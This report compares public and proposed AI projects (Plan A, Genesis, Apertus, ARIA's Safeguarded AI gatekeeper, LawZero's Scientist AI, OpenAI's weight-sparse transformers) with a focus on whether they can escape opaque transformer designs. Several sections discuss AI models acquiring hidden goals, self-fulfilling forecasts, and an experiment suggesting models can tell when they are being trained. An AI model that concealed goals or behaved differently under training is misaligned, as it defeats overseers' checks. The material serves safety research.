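Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's report on a centralised project proposes several safety teams working in parallel. This could ease the difficulty in Cowan's model, where a central authority tries one technology at a time and may settle on the wrong one. One team could work on readable reasoning while another built something interpretable from the start. But if all the teams received the same inherited model, they would produce several opinions about one design. The benefit depends on whether a team may start from something else and gets enough computing power to test its approach.

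*AI 2040: Plan A* comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and avoids a merger. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, require more transparency from laboratories and spread power across more companies and countries. In the summary by Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing. About 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another, and the necessary hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new one. *Plan A* puts the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

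Under Plan A every company would keep its own models and staff, so the inherited design would survive in several places. The companies would gain time, which MacAskill also hopes to get from a monopoly. Several slowed developers might use that time in more varied ways than a single one would. But a company that moved to a less capable design could still lose customers, unless the regulator asked every company to do the same. The slower pace alone would help more with experiments that take years than with those that make a product worse.

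The most sceptical text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that first appeared in November 2025. The agreement would halt dangerous advances in AI until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe, while letting people keep using safe existing applications. Scher and colleagues distrust deep learning itself, so they would not expect a single careful developer to make it safe by taking more time.

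A halt would also change what a later project inherited. MacAskill's organisation would order more chips and train more people on ever larger transformers each year, which would make transformers harder to abandon. During a long halt, the chips would wear out and many of the specialists would find other work. The trained models would still exist, and companies would still be earning money from them. But a project that began after ten years of this would have to buy hardware and train staff whichever design it chose, so the old design would have lost much of its advantage.

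## Public AI projects now running: the Genesis Mission and Apertus

MacAskill's organisation and the merged OpenBrain are hypothetical, but governments already pay for AI programmes whose main aim is not profit. The Genesis Mission is an American effort to speed up science with AI. Apertus is a family of language models from Swiss public universities. Neither is a consolidated project, because neither replaces the private AI companies, but both show which designs public teams choose when they have no investors to repay.

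### Genesis: public science on company models

President Trump established Genesis by executive order in November 2025, as Exchange Monitor's *DOE picks 278 projects for the Genesis Mission* reports. The Department of Energy leads it. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) reports that the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Work on a shared computing platform began with the first $320 million. Officials have compared the mission to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, according to MeriTalk's *DOE announces first 278 Genesis Mission projects*. But each of those had a single goal, while Genesis supports hundreds of unrelated projects.

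The Department of Energy chose the first 278 Genesis Mission projects in July 2026. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 5,000 teams had applied, and that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the mission as a whole. The call for projects offered much less, $293 million, or about $1 million per project. The largest award is $60 million over three years for Prometheus, which Idaho National Laboratory leads. Prometheus aims to halve the development time and operating costs of nuclear reactors (Nuclear News, *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*, 2026). MIT is taking part in 15 projects, in fields such as manufacturing and nuclear physics (MIT, 2026).

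The scientists get their AI from companies. The US Department of Energy (2026) promises the winning teams advanced models and software from industry partners, along with time on the national laboratories' supercomputers, in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that 11 companies pledged a further $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD promised $1 billion and $500 million, together more than 60 per cent of the total, and OpenAI promised $200 million.

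Gifts of this kind raise the cost of switching. Suppose a team could use a commercial model for $400,000 or build a more legible one for $600,000. The team might think legibility is worth the extra $200,000. If a company then gives the team $400,000 of credits for the commercial model, that model becomes free, and the legible one now costs $600,000 more. Credits for computing time are less restrictive, since a team could presumably run its own design on the donated chips, but those chips suit transformers best.

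Companies lead only 19 of the Genesis projects, while universities lead 168, national laboratories 87 and nonprofit organisations four. But 157 companies take part, compared with 142 universities, partly because the Department of Energy required large teams to have an industrial partner. These are counts of institutions, so they do not show how many of the researchers work for companies.

The department's announcement does not mention interpretability. It lists problems such as mineral extraction, chip design and fusion, and describes the projects as new ways of working with AI. Some of the 278 teams may well be studying interpretable models, since a physicist often needs to know why a model makes a prediction. But their budgets of around $1 million are far too small to train a new kind of large language model.

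### Apertus: a public model made with company tools

The Apertus team did train its own model. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released it in September 2025 as two transformers, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how they were trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, with about 40 per cent of the text not in English. Training the larger model took around 6 million chip-hours on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, using up to 4,096 of its 10,752 Nvidia chips at once.

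A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed to train a transformer at six operations per weight per token. For the larger model this gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

close to the team's own estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴. That is a third of the figure *AI 2027* gives for GPT-4, and about 150 times below the level at which MacAskill's treaty would require permission.

| Part | Where it came from | What the Swiss team changed |
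|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Standard transformer, tested against a copy of Meta's Llama | New activation function and some extra normalisation |
| Training software | Nvidia's Megatron-LM | Extensions for the new parts |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Mistral, a French AI company | 47 special tokens |
| Data | Public collections, mostly from the web | Removed sites that had opted out of AI crawling, and personal details |
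| Chips | Nvidia | Nothing |
| Core team | 17 people from ETH Zurich and EPFL | – |

The other contributors came mainly from Swiss universities and the supercomputing centre. Apertus took no staff from a commercial laboratory, yet it has the same basic design as the commercial models because companies had published the tools and the recipe, and the team could download them. Breaking up a laboratory, or leaving its employees out of a public project, would therefore not by itself keep the project from inheriting that design.

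The Apertus team was willing to change standard design and training methods, and one change served a public purpose. Ordinary training scores the model's prediction of every token, so a model that sees the same passage many times may learn to recite it, which can infringe copyright or expose private details. The team used Goldfish loss, which leaves about one token in 50 out of the scoring. The preceding text determines which tokens are skipped, so a repeated passage has the same gaps every time and the model never learns to fill them. This suppressed recitation even of passages the model had seen 128 times, with little effect on performance. A new activation function and optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) also helped. In a test with 3 billion weights, the revised design matched a well-tuned Llama-style model after training on 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens.

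The Apertus team put off larger changes. It considered mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network, but left them out because they were not "derisked enough" when training began, even though they are still transformers and many companies already used them. The team also did not have time to work out the best learning rate for the larger model. Late in training it tried a less precise number format that ran about 26 per cent faster, but after some 300 billion tokens the model's predictions suddenly got much worse, and the team went back to the old format. An interpretable architecture would have been far riskier than either of these design changes.

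In July 2026, within a year of the first release, the team released Apertus 1.5, which adds images, audio and an optional mode in which the model writes out its reasoning. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) states that the architecture is unchanged. The team continued training the old models, using 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller one and 2 trillion for the larger. The larger model's extra training was only 13 per cent of the original 15 trillion tokens, whereas a new architecture would have meant starting again from random weights.

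Apertus's core team changed more than its design did. Only six of the first team's 17 members were among the 23 in the second, although the same three researchers led both. The next generation could still start from a new design. Public AI, the model's international distributor, said in its July announcement, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), that Apertus 2 should follow in months, not years.

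### A model can be open without being interpretable

Apertus publishes all five things that Xu and colleagues say a fully open project publishes: its weights, data, code, training recipes and the values it trains the model to follow. Most "open" models from companies come with weights and little else. Public AI promises users "complete visibility into how the model was built and how it behaves". That is fair about how the model was built, but its 70 billion weights are as hard to interpret as those of any other transformer, so users can see how it behaves only by running it.

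Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians whose actions contradict what they once said. Its editor Samuel Hufschmid told CSCS (2026) that with Apertus the newsroom knows what it is building on. The newsroom can check the model's training data and keep the model on its own computers. But if Apertus flags a councillor's vote as contradicting an old speech, a journalist can't determine from the weights how it reached that conclusion, and still has to read the speech.

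A system can also be interpretable without being open. A bank that kept its loan decision tree secret would know the exact reason for each refusal, but its customers would not.

Openness does help people interpret a model after it is built. Outsiders can compare saved versions of Apertus from different stages of training to see when an ability appeared, or search the training data for the source of a mistake. The report on version 1.5 includes interpretability among its evaluations, but the architecture has not changed, so that work concerns a model whose design is still opaque. The new reasoning mode produces text that people can read, but Swiss AI's official model description, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, presents it as a way to improve performance. It raises the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. Because the mode made Apertus better as well as more legible, it does not show whether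 a public team would accept a worse model to get one it could understand.

### Advice to countries that are behind

A government that wanted its own leading model would need much more money than Apertus had, and might be even less willing to experiment. In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues for caution about methods. He was responding to the American government's decision to use export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, for domestic security reasons. Allies lost access as a side effect.

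Leicht argues that if the best models bring decisive economic and military power, and allies cannot rely on the United States to supply them, then those allies need a leading model of their own, whatever it costs. To get one, they should "compete on what we know to work". Leicht is scathing about European subsidies for speculative research, saying they would produce nothing until after American superintelligence had arrived. The project would probably start with the European Union, Canada and Australia. Reed, introducing an interview with Leicht, puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years.

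Leicht invites some readers to take the essay as a plan and others to take it as proof that the idea is absurd. Leicht doubts its premises, partly because the current technical approach might fail and let a different one catch up. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht instead advises countries to secure several sources of imported AI and build weaker models at home. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to the original essay, guywj suggests that allies first pool their control over parts of the AI supply chain and bargain for access. Either course would leave these countries using opaque American models, with no say in the design.

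*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, also proposes that countries pool their computing power, researchers and data, but it puts less emphasis on proven methods. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) see no guarantee that making systems ever larger will be "a sufficient, efficient, or wise choice". They want many small exploratory efforts and a few large, varied ones. They also think public projects could focus on trustworthiness because such projects don't have to pursue short-term profit.

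The difference is partly due to money. The memo estimates that in October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, almost 14 times the other G7 countries' combined 79,000. It projects that the hardware for a leading training run will cost $20.6 billion by 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. With so much less computing power, countries that copied the leaders' method would probably stay behind. Leicht proposes spending enough to match the leaders, while Abecassis and colleagues look for methods that need less computing power.

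Suppose copying would give a coalition a model 80 per cent as good as the leader's, while a new method has a one-in-ten chance of matching the leader and otherwise yields a model 40 per cent as good. The new method averages 46 per cent, so copying is much better if a nearly-as-good model is nearly as useful. But if only a leading model protects a country, as Leicht assumes, copying is certain to fail and the new method has a 10 per cent chance of success. Leicht's premises therefore favour proven methods only if the coalition has the resources to catch up by using them, and otherwise favour the riskier new method.

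That gamble need not be on an interpretable design. Abecassis and colleagues want members to share a single expensive round of initial training and adapt the result to different uses, so every member would inherit the same architecture. They hope to recruit researchers who reject "opaque corporate development", but "opaque" there refers to corporate secrecy, not to networks that nobody can read. Their project could satisfy those recruits by publishing everything, as Apertus does.

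### Why both projects use transformers

In every test, the Apertus team compared one transformer with another. The results show that the new parts were worth having, but not how a different kind of system would have done. Transformers may work best, which is the obvious explanation for choosing one, and the tests are consistent with that but do not establish it.

The Apertus team's small budget only partly explains its choice of a familiar architecture. The team tried its ideas on models with 1.5 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of text, and by the same rule of thumb each test needed about one 7,500th of the computing for the final model. Twenty more tests would have added less than 0.3 per cent. A first test of an unfamiliar architecture would therefore have needed little computing, though writing the software for it might have been expensive. But the team could not afford to train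 a full-size model and then find that a promising small result had been misleading. Genesis has much more money, but its purpose is to get scientists using AI, so little would go to new architectures even if its budget doubled.

The inherited tools clearly mattered. Megatron-LM and a published recipe saved the Apertus team a lot of work, and Genesis takes over finished models. But companies wrote those tools because transformers had already proved successful. Both the convenience of the tools and the merits of the design therefore favor transformers, and neither project shows how much each contributed to the choice.

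Public projects also face rivalry, despite the lack of a profit motive. The Energy Department wants Genesis to strengthen American leadership in science and technology. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, told CSCS that it was not about competing with private companies' best models, but its users can switch to other free models. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that people downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, but that weaknesses on important tasks make it less competitive. A legible model that performed worse would probably have found fewer users, and a public laboratory without users may struggle to justify its next grant.

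A simpler possibility is that nobody asked for an interpretable design. The Swiss team wanted to respect the owners of its training data and serve neglected languages, and it changed its methods to do so. Genesis aims to speed up science. Because neither project answers to investors, both could pursue aims that a company might have neglected, but understanding the system's internal workings was not a main aim of either.

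Apertus 2 may help a little to explain why public projects choose transformers. If the team has more chips and time, compares transformers with something quite different and still chooses a transformer, a small budget will be a weaker explanation. But the choice could still reflect the advantages of the software and chips built for transformers, or the team's need to compete for users. Public programmes that asked for a different kind of AI from the beginning are a better test of whether the lack of such an aim explains the choice.

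## Two programmes set up to build a different kind of AI: Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI

Two research programmes set out from the beginning to build a different kind of AI. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research. It set out to use mathematical proofs of safety as a safeguard on AI. Scientist AI is a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that predicts what is true without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is trying to build it. Neither programme had shareholders or existing customers to satisfy when it started.

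### Proofs about a model that nobody can read

David Dalrymple, Safeguarded AI's first director, thought that testing could not make a powerful model safe. Developers put a list of questions to the model, or ask skilled users to provoke it, but the results reveal little about inputs that nobody tried. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would allow an AI system to operate only with a guarantee covering a whole family of conditions. It works in four steps:

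1. People and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the part of the world where the system will act, such as an electricity grid.
2. They add a specification of what counts as safe. It might require, for instance, that the AI has less than a stated probability of injuring anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
3. One AI system supplies a controller, which chooses actions, and another searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the mathematical model.
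4. A simple program, itself formally verified, checks the proof, and the controller runs only if the proof passes. A faster check can also run during operation and hand over to a more cautious backup controller when it fails.

A heated tank shows why the checker does not have to understand the controller. Suppose a neural network sets the heater's power u, which the software limits to between 0 and 1, and the tank's temperature T above its surroundings changes each minute according to

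next T = 0.9 × T + 5 × u.

The specification is that T must never exceed 50. If T is at most 50 now, it will be at most 0.9 × 50 + 5 × 1 = 50 a minute later, so a tank that starts below 50 stays there whatever the network does. Anyone can check this without looking at the network's weights. But the proof covers only the model of the tank. If the real tank keeps 92 per cent of its heat each minute instead of 90, the temperature can climb towards 62.5, and checking the proof would not reveal the problem.

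Proofs about a power grid would be far harder to find, and Dalrymple expected AI rather than people to find them. He wanted "black-box advanced AI systems" to do the searching, since a proof's correctness does not depend on how it was found. All three AI components of the gatekeeper would build on existing frontier models. One would help to write the mathematics, another would search for proofs, and further training would turn a third into a controller that was easier to verify. The programme would therefore keep the opaque design and add the modelling language, the specifications and the checker.

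This arrangement might help with a difficulty in MacAskill's plan, which is that a project could end up relying on opaque systems to design their own replacement. If the project accepted a replacement only with a proof that it was safe, it would not have to trust the systems that designed it. Somebody would still have to define mathematically what makes a replacement safe, which is much harder than setting a temperature limit.

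Dalrymple also hoped to weaken rivalry between states. In a simple game-theoretic model, rivals would have reason to cooperate if gatekept AI could end the period of acute danger in under 15 years and deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. A working demonstration might persuade them that gatekept AI could meet both conditions.

### The cancelled machine-learning award

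ARIA opened a competition for the machine-learning part of the programme in June 2025. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, to a single British nonprofit for two years' work. For-profit companies and universities could not host the research because ARIA did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards, though either could set up a separate nonprofit to apply. Applicants had to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do and forecast how much ordinary progress in AI would improve on that without their work.

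That forecast proved decisive. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from November, Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded expectations. Shortly before applications closed on 1 October, Dalrymple told colleagues that the competition would more likely than not end without a winner, because many of the capabilities it was meant to fund would "come online soon by default". ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they should not stop immediately, and its chief executive agreed.

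The £18 million went to tools. Nora Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, describes the new plan in the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). Ammann wants an open-source toolkit with which large numbers of AI agents can write software, hardware designs and scientific models that come with machine-checked proofs. The money pays for a common mathematical language for describing systems, a database that checks proofs as agents submit them, and ways for people to inspect the results. Ammann also says the plan changed because an international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely to arrive in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI instead of persuading states to keep it behind gatekeepers.

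ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for uses such as energy and transport, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would keep high-risk models off the open market. They had not, so attackers could use these models too. An earlier American programme had shown that formally verified software could withstand determined attackers, even on a manned helicopter, but writing the proofs had taken people a great deal of work. Under the *Safeguarded AI* funding call open in late 2026, teams use AI to write such proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build.

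### Was this lock-in?

ARIA's decision was not a harmful case of lock-in by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard. ARIA did not pass over a known better design, because the award would have paid for further training of existing frontier models in any case. It was also not protecting past spending, since it cancelled the competition after paying a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

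The award's value depended on how much progress it would add to what companies would have made anyway. Suppose existing models could prove 40 per cent of some set of safety properties, and the winning team would have raised that to 70 per cent by the end of 2027. If commercial progress would have brought it to 65 per cent without the award, the £18 million would have bought five percentage points rather than thirty. A public funder in that position does well to use the inherited tools and spend its money on work companies are neglecting.

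This reasoning is weaker for one of the award's four objectives, training networks to be easy to verify. Companies have strong reasons to build models that are good at code and mathematics, so better proof search would probably arrive by default, but they have less obvious reason to make networks easy to verify. That objective was the closest the award came to changing the networks themselves, and the general trend in capabilities is not evidence that anyone else will pursue it.

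The toolkit may also strengthen the inherited design. Dalrymple expects frontier laboratories to train their next models on it, because a proof checker gives feedback that an AI system can hardly cheat, and models better at proofs will make the toolkit more valuable. This is the feedback loop in Arthur's account of increasing returns. If the toolkit works, power stations and hospitals that now keep opaque models out for lack of assurance could start using them, and would then have less reason to pay for an interpretable alternative.

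ARIA could also wait for better models because companies were paying to develop them. A consolidated project would have no outside developers at the frontier, so it would have to pay for any progress on the old design from the same budget as work on a new one.

### Scientist AI: prediction without goals

Bengio thinks current AI models can acquire goals that nobody chose, both from imitating human writing, which is full of people pursuing their aims, and from later training for approval. He proposes instead a system that estimates how likely a statement is to be true and has no goals that could influence its estimate.

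The founding paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), divides this into two learning tasks. One produces a world model, meaning a set of theories that explain the data, each weighted by its probability. The other produces an inference machine, which turns the weighted theories into answers. Suppose the data give a probability of 0.7 to the theory that a drug kills an infection and 0.3 to the theory that it only relieves the symptoms. If 80 per cent of patients would recover under the former theory and 10 per cent under the latter, the chance that a patient recovers is

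0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

Only the weights 0.7 and 0.3 have to come from observations. The world model can simulate as many patients as the inference machine needs for training.

An ordinary network might answer 0.75 when asked directly about recovery, even though its answers to the separate questions imply 0.59. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether today's frontier models avoid this inconsistency without special training. It cites earlier work in which language models broke simpler rules, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one.

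LawZero's later papers divide the work differently. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network called the Predictor, which estimates the probability of any statement. A second model, the Explainer, proposes other statements that bear on it, such as the two theories about the drug. The Predictor can estimate the probability directly, or it can first estimate the probabilities of the Explainer's statements and average over them, as in the sum above. Its training penalises inconsistencies among the probabilities.

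Two rules are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. The first is that, before training, LawZero would rewrite the data to separate facts from reports of what people said. A thousand web pages claiming that the Earth is flat would become a thousand true records that somebody made the claim, and the Predictor would still have to work out whether the Earth is flat. The second rule, consequence invariance, forbids any training signal that depends on what happens in the world after the Predictor answers, so the Predictor has no incentive to make its own forecasts come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates that danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match.

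From these rules Bengio and colleagues derive a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when untrained Predictors, with random weights, are sorted into bands by their score on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply the dangerous share in any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

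The argument that R is small is that a harmful plan would need many errors to occur together. If a plan needs the Predictor to underestimate the danger on 30 separate occasions, and each error has an even chance of happening by accident, all 30 will happen together about once in a billion times. But this assumes that the errors are independent, and a network that had somehow acquired a hidden goal could make all 30 for the same reason. C is meant to account for such networks. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because training gives no signal pointing towards these networks and so should find them only by accident, but they do not measure it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the bound also leaves out misuse by people, honest mistakes, and agents built on top of the Predictor.

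### What LawZero takes from existing AI

Scientist AI would keep most of what a consolidated project is likely to inherit. Bengio and colleagues say the Predictor could use the same architectures, data and amount of computing as an ordinary language model, though they have not tested this. LawZero grew out of Mila, a Montreal AI research institute, and had about 40 staff in July 2026 (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Nvidia donated part of LawZero's computing, according to an announcement that month (LawZero, 2026).

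The data would need rewriting, and Bengio and colleagues specify the form it must take but don't supply a finished method. The computing need not be prohibitive. Running a transformer takes roughly two operations per weight per token, a third of what training takes. If a model with 8 billion weights read the 15 trillion tokens that Apertus was trained on and wrote a version of the same length, it would need about 5 × 10²³ operations, or 8 per cent of the computing used to train the larger Apertus model. The harder problem is whether an existing model could sort facts from claims reliably enough.

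A project that wanted the full benefit of the safety argument would, however, have to set aside the trained models, the part of its inheritance that governments would most want. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues start the Predictor from random weights because a random network has no coherent goals, and their safety bound uses the same starting point. If LawZero began instead with a commercial model, which has already learned to imitate people with plans, there would be much less reason to think that dangerous Predictors were rare at the outset.

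LawZero's practical work so far stays closer to existing models. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero planned at its launch to begin with open-source ones. Its immediate aim is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing systems. The guardrail would estimate the risk that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that risk is too high. Patriquin reports that LawZero may also work with Cohere, a Canadian developer, to build its methods into Cohere's models. LawZero may later build an entirely new model.

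Neither the white paper nor the formal paper reports how well a trained Predictor performs. LawZero lists an experiment among its research, but it used existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion weights and did not test whether Scientist AI works. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence of a passage, then asked it which sentence it was. All the models could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because one of the disturbances resembles a technique developers use in training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained.

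The modest start is partly due to limited funding. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio described plans that would cost far more than LawZero had. It had raised about $35 million from donors and hoped to raise hundreds of millions with government help, but a frontier-scale model would cost billions.

Wiblin asked why the companies were not building Scientist AI if it might be more capable as well as safer. Bengio answered that they were so intent on surviving the competition that they focused entirely on small changes to the current recipe. They could afford a different one, but it would also take people and code. His answer, which he based on conversations with people inside the companies, directly supports the claim that rivalry keeps developers on the inherited design. But he was also explaining why they had not taken up his own proposal. He conceded that they may not have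 understood it, since the mathematics was still unpublished. Or they may have understood it and expected it to work less well.

Wiblin also suggested that competition might help. A leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI would fall behind if the bet failed, but a company that was already losing might see it as a chance to leap ahead. Bengio found this plausible. A merger would remove both the losing company and the competitive pressure on the leaders. Switching to Scientist AI would still require people and code, but it should cost less than most alternatives because the chips and the architecture could stay the same. Bengio does not favour a single project, and would rather see control of very strong AI spread among many parties than held by one or two companies or governments.

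### How much of each system people could read

| Part | Where it comes from | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguarded AI (original plan)** | | |
| World model and specification | People, with AI assistants | Yes, with effort |
| Proof search | Existing frontier model | No |
| Proof checker | New, small program | Yes |
| Controller | Network adapted from a frontier model | No |
| **Scientist AI (2026 design)** | | |
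| Predictor | New network on a standard architecture | No |
| Explainer's statements | A second trained model | Yes |
| Guardrail | The Predictor and a risk limit that people set | Only the limit |

In Safeguarded AI, people can read the specifications and assumptions behind a proof. Ammann observes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on these, so people must audit them with particular care. A toolkit could help by looking for edge cases and hidden assumptions, such as the 90 per cent figure in the tank example. The toolkit would not explain why a controller acts as it does within the limits of its proof. A grid controller might be provably unable to cause a blackout and still cut power to one district more often than another, for reasons nobody could find in its weights.

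Scientist AI's readable reasoning is better than an ordinary chain of thought. When the Predictor averages over the Explainer's statements, those statements and their probabilities determine the final number, so a reader of the drug example can see how 0.7, 0.8 and the rest combine to make 0.59. But the reader cannot see why the Predictor gave the first theory 0.7, because that figure comes from an opaque network. When the Predictor answers directly, the reader sees only the answer.

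Fornasiere and colleagues call the Explainer's statements interpretable fragments of a world model that is otherwise implicit in the network. They hope to eventually give the system a complete causal model. Until then, Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor could in principle hold beliefs that it cannot express in words, and that its weights could contain a goal hidden by coherent explanations. They argue that such a goal would either show up in the statements or cause a pattern of errors that training penalises. If they are right, the network could be safe without being interpretable, and after-the-fact interpretability would be useful mainly for checking their assumptions.

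Such checks may be necessary because, as Bengio and colleagues admit, consequence invariance is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour. An inspector would have to examine the training process, including the data and the rule for choosing which version of the network to keep. A consolidated project could give its own inspectors that access, but a foreign government would have to ask for it.

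## What an interpretable design costs on existing chips and software: weight-sparse transformers

Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI both keep a network whose weights nobody can read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to change the network itself in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models in which almost every weight is zero, and could then trace some of the models' behaviour one connection at a time. The models are still transformers, but they need far more computing than ordinary ones of equal ability. Some of that extra computing is due to the chips and some is not, so the models can be used to estimate how strongly inherited chips tie a project to the opaque design.

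### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others. A neuron with only a few connections has much less room for superposition, the overlapping of concepts that makes trained models hard to interpret.

Gao and colleagues start with a dense network and train it in the usual way, except that after every step the training program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then fewer and fewer over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can return if a later step makes it large enough. The program also sets three-quarters of the signals at each point in the network to zero, because doing this to a moderate degree makes the models easier to interpret.

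The models learned from Python code written by older, opaque OpenAI models, so the inherited design supplied their training data. The researchers set 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. To find the parts responsible for a task, they attached a switch to every node, meaning a neuron or one of the channels that carry signals between layers. A switched-off node sends its average value for every input. The researchers then trained the switches while leaving the weights fixed, rewarding good answers and penalising every node that stayed on. They kept just enough nodes to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about e^(−0.15), or 86 per cent. These nodes and the connections between them are the circuit for that task.

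### A circuit that closes quotation marks

A piece of text in Python can start with a single or a double quotation mark, and it has to end with the same kind. One model does this with 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening mark. One, the detector, gives a positive signal for either kind of mark. The other, the classifier, gives a positive signal for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
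2. When the text is about to end, an attention operation in a later layer compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token. The query is practically constant and the key is the detector's signal, so the operation picks out the opening mark.
3. The same operation copies the classifier's signal from the opening mark to the current token. If the signal is positive, the model predicts a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

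Suppose the match between query and key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at each of four other tokens. Attention weights each token by the exponential of its match, so the opening mark gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 4), or 99 per cent of the weight. The classifier's signal is therefore passed on at almost full strength.

The circuit still closed strings correctly when the researchers froze the rest of the model, but the model failed when they froze the circuit and left everything else running. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of what a neuron does. It doesn't account for everything the circuit's parts do, though. The two neurons and two attention channels at its center have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them.

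Another circuit judges how deeply a list is nested inside other lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to treat the list as if it were not nested. The prediction held, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. A safety inspector would want to predict weaknesses from the mechanism like this, before anyone runs into them.

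Understanding each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the researchers had picked tasks that looked simple. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, raised a concern in a comment on leogao's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a forum post with the same title as the paper. His concern was that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involves a lot more than two neurons and two attention channels.

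### Simpler circuits at 100 to 1,000 times the computing

The model that closes quotation marks has 118 million weights and the one that counts brackets has 475 million, including zeros, according to *circuit sparsity*, the notes that accompany the released models. When sparse and dense models predicted text equally well, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but also makes it less capable. Making it larger without adding nonzero weights shrinks its circuits and makes it more capable, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

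"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" estimates that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. No merger could make up for that difference at the frontier. Even if a project spent all of MacAskill's proposed tenfold increase in computing on sparsity, its model would still be much weaker than its rivals' models.

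A consolidated project could carry out a more modest version. The researchers hope to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, and look in them for patterns that also occur in stronger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations. A penalty of 100 to 1,000 would raise this to between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶, or roughly 1.5 to 16 times *AI 2027*'s figure for GPT-4. That is a lot of computation for a model of GPT-3's ability, but a state could supply it, and it is below the level at which MacAskill's treaty would require permission. The calculation assumes that the penalty stays the same in much larger models, which nobody has shown.

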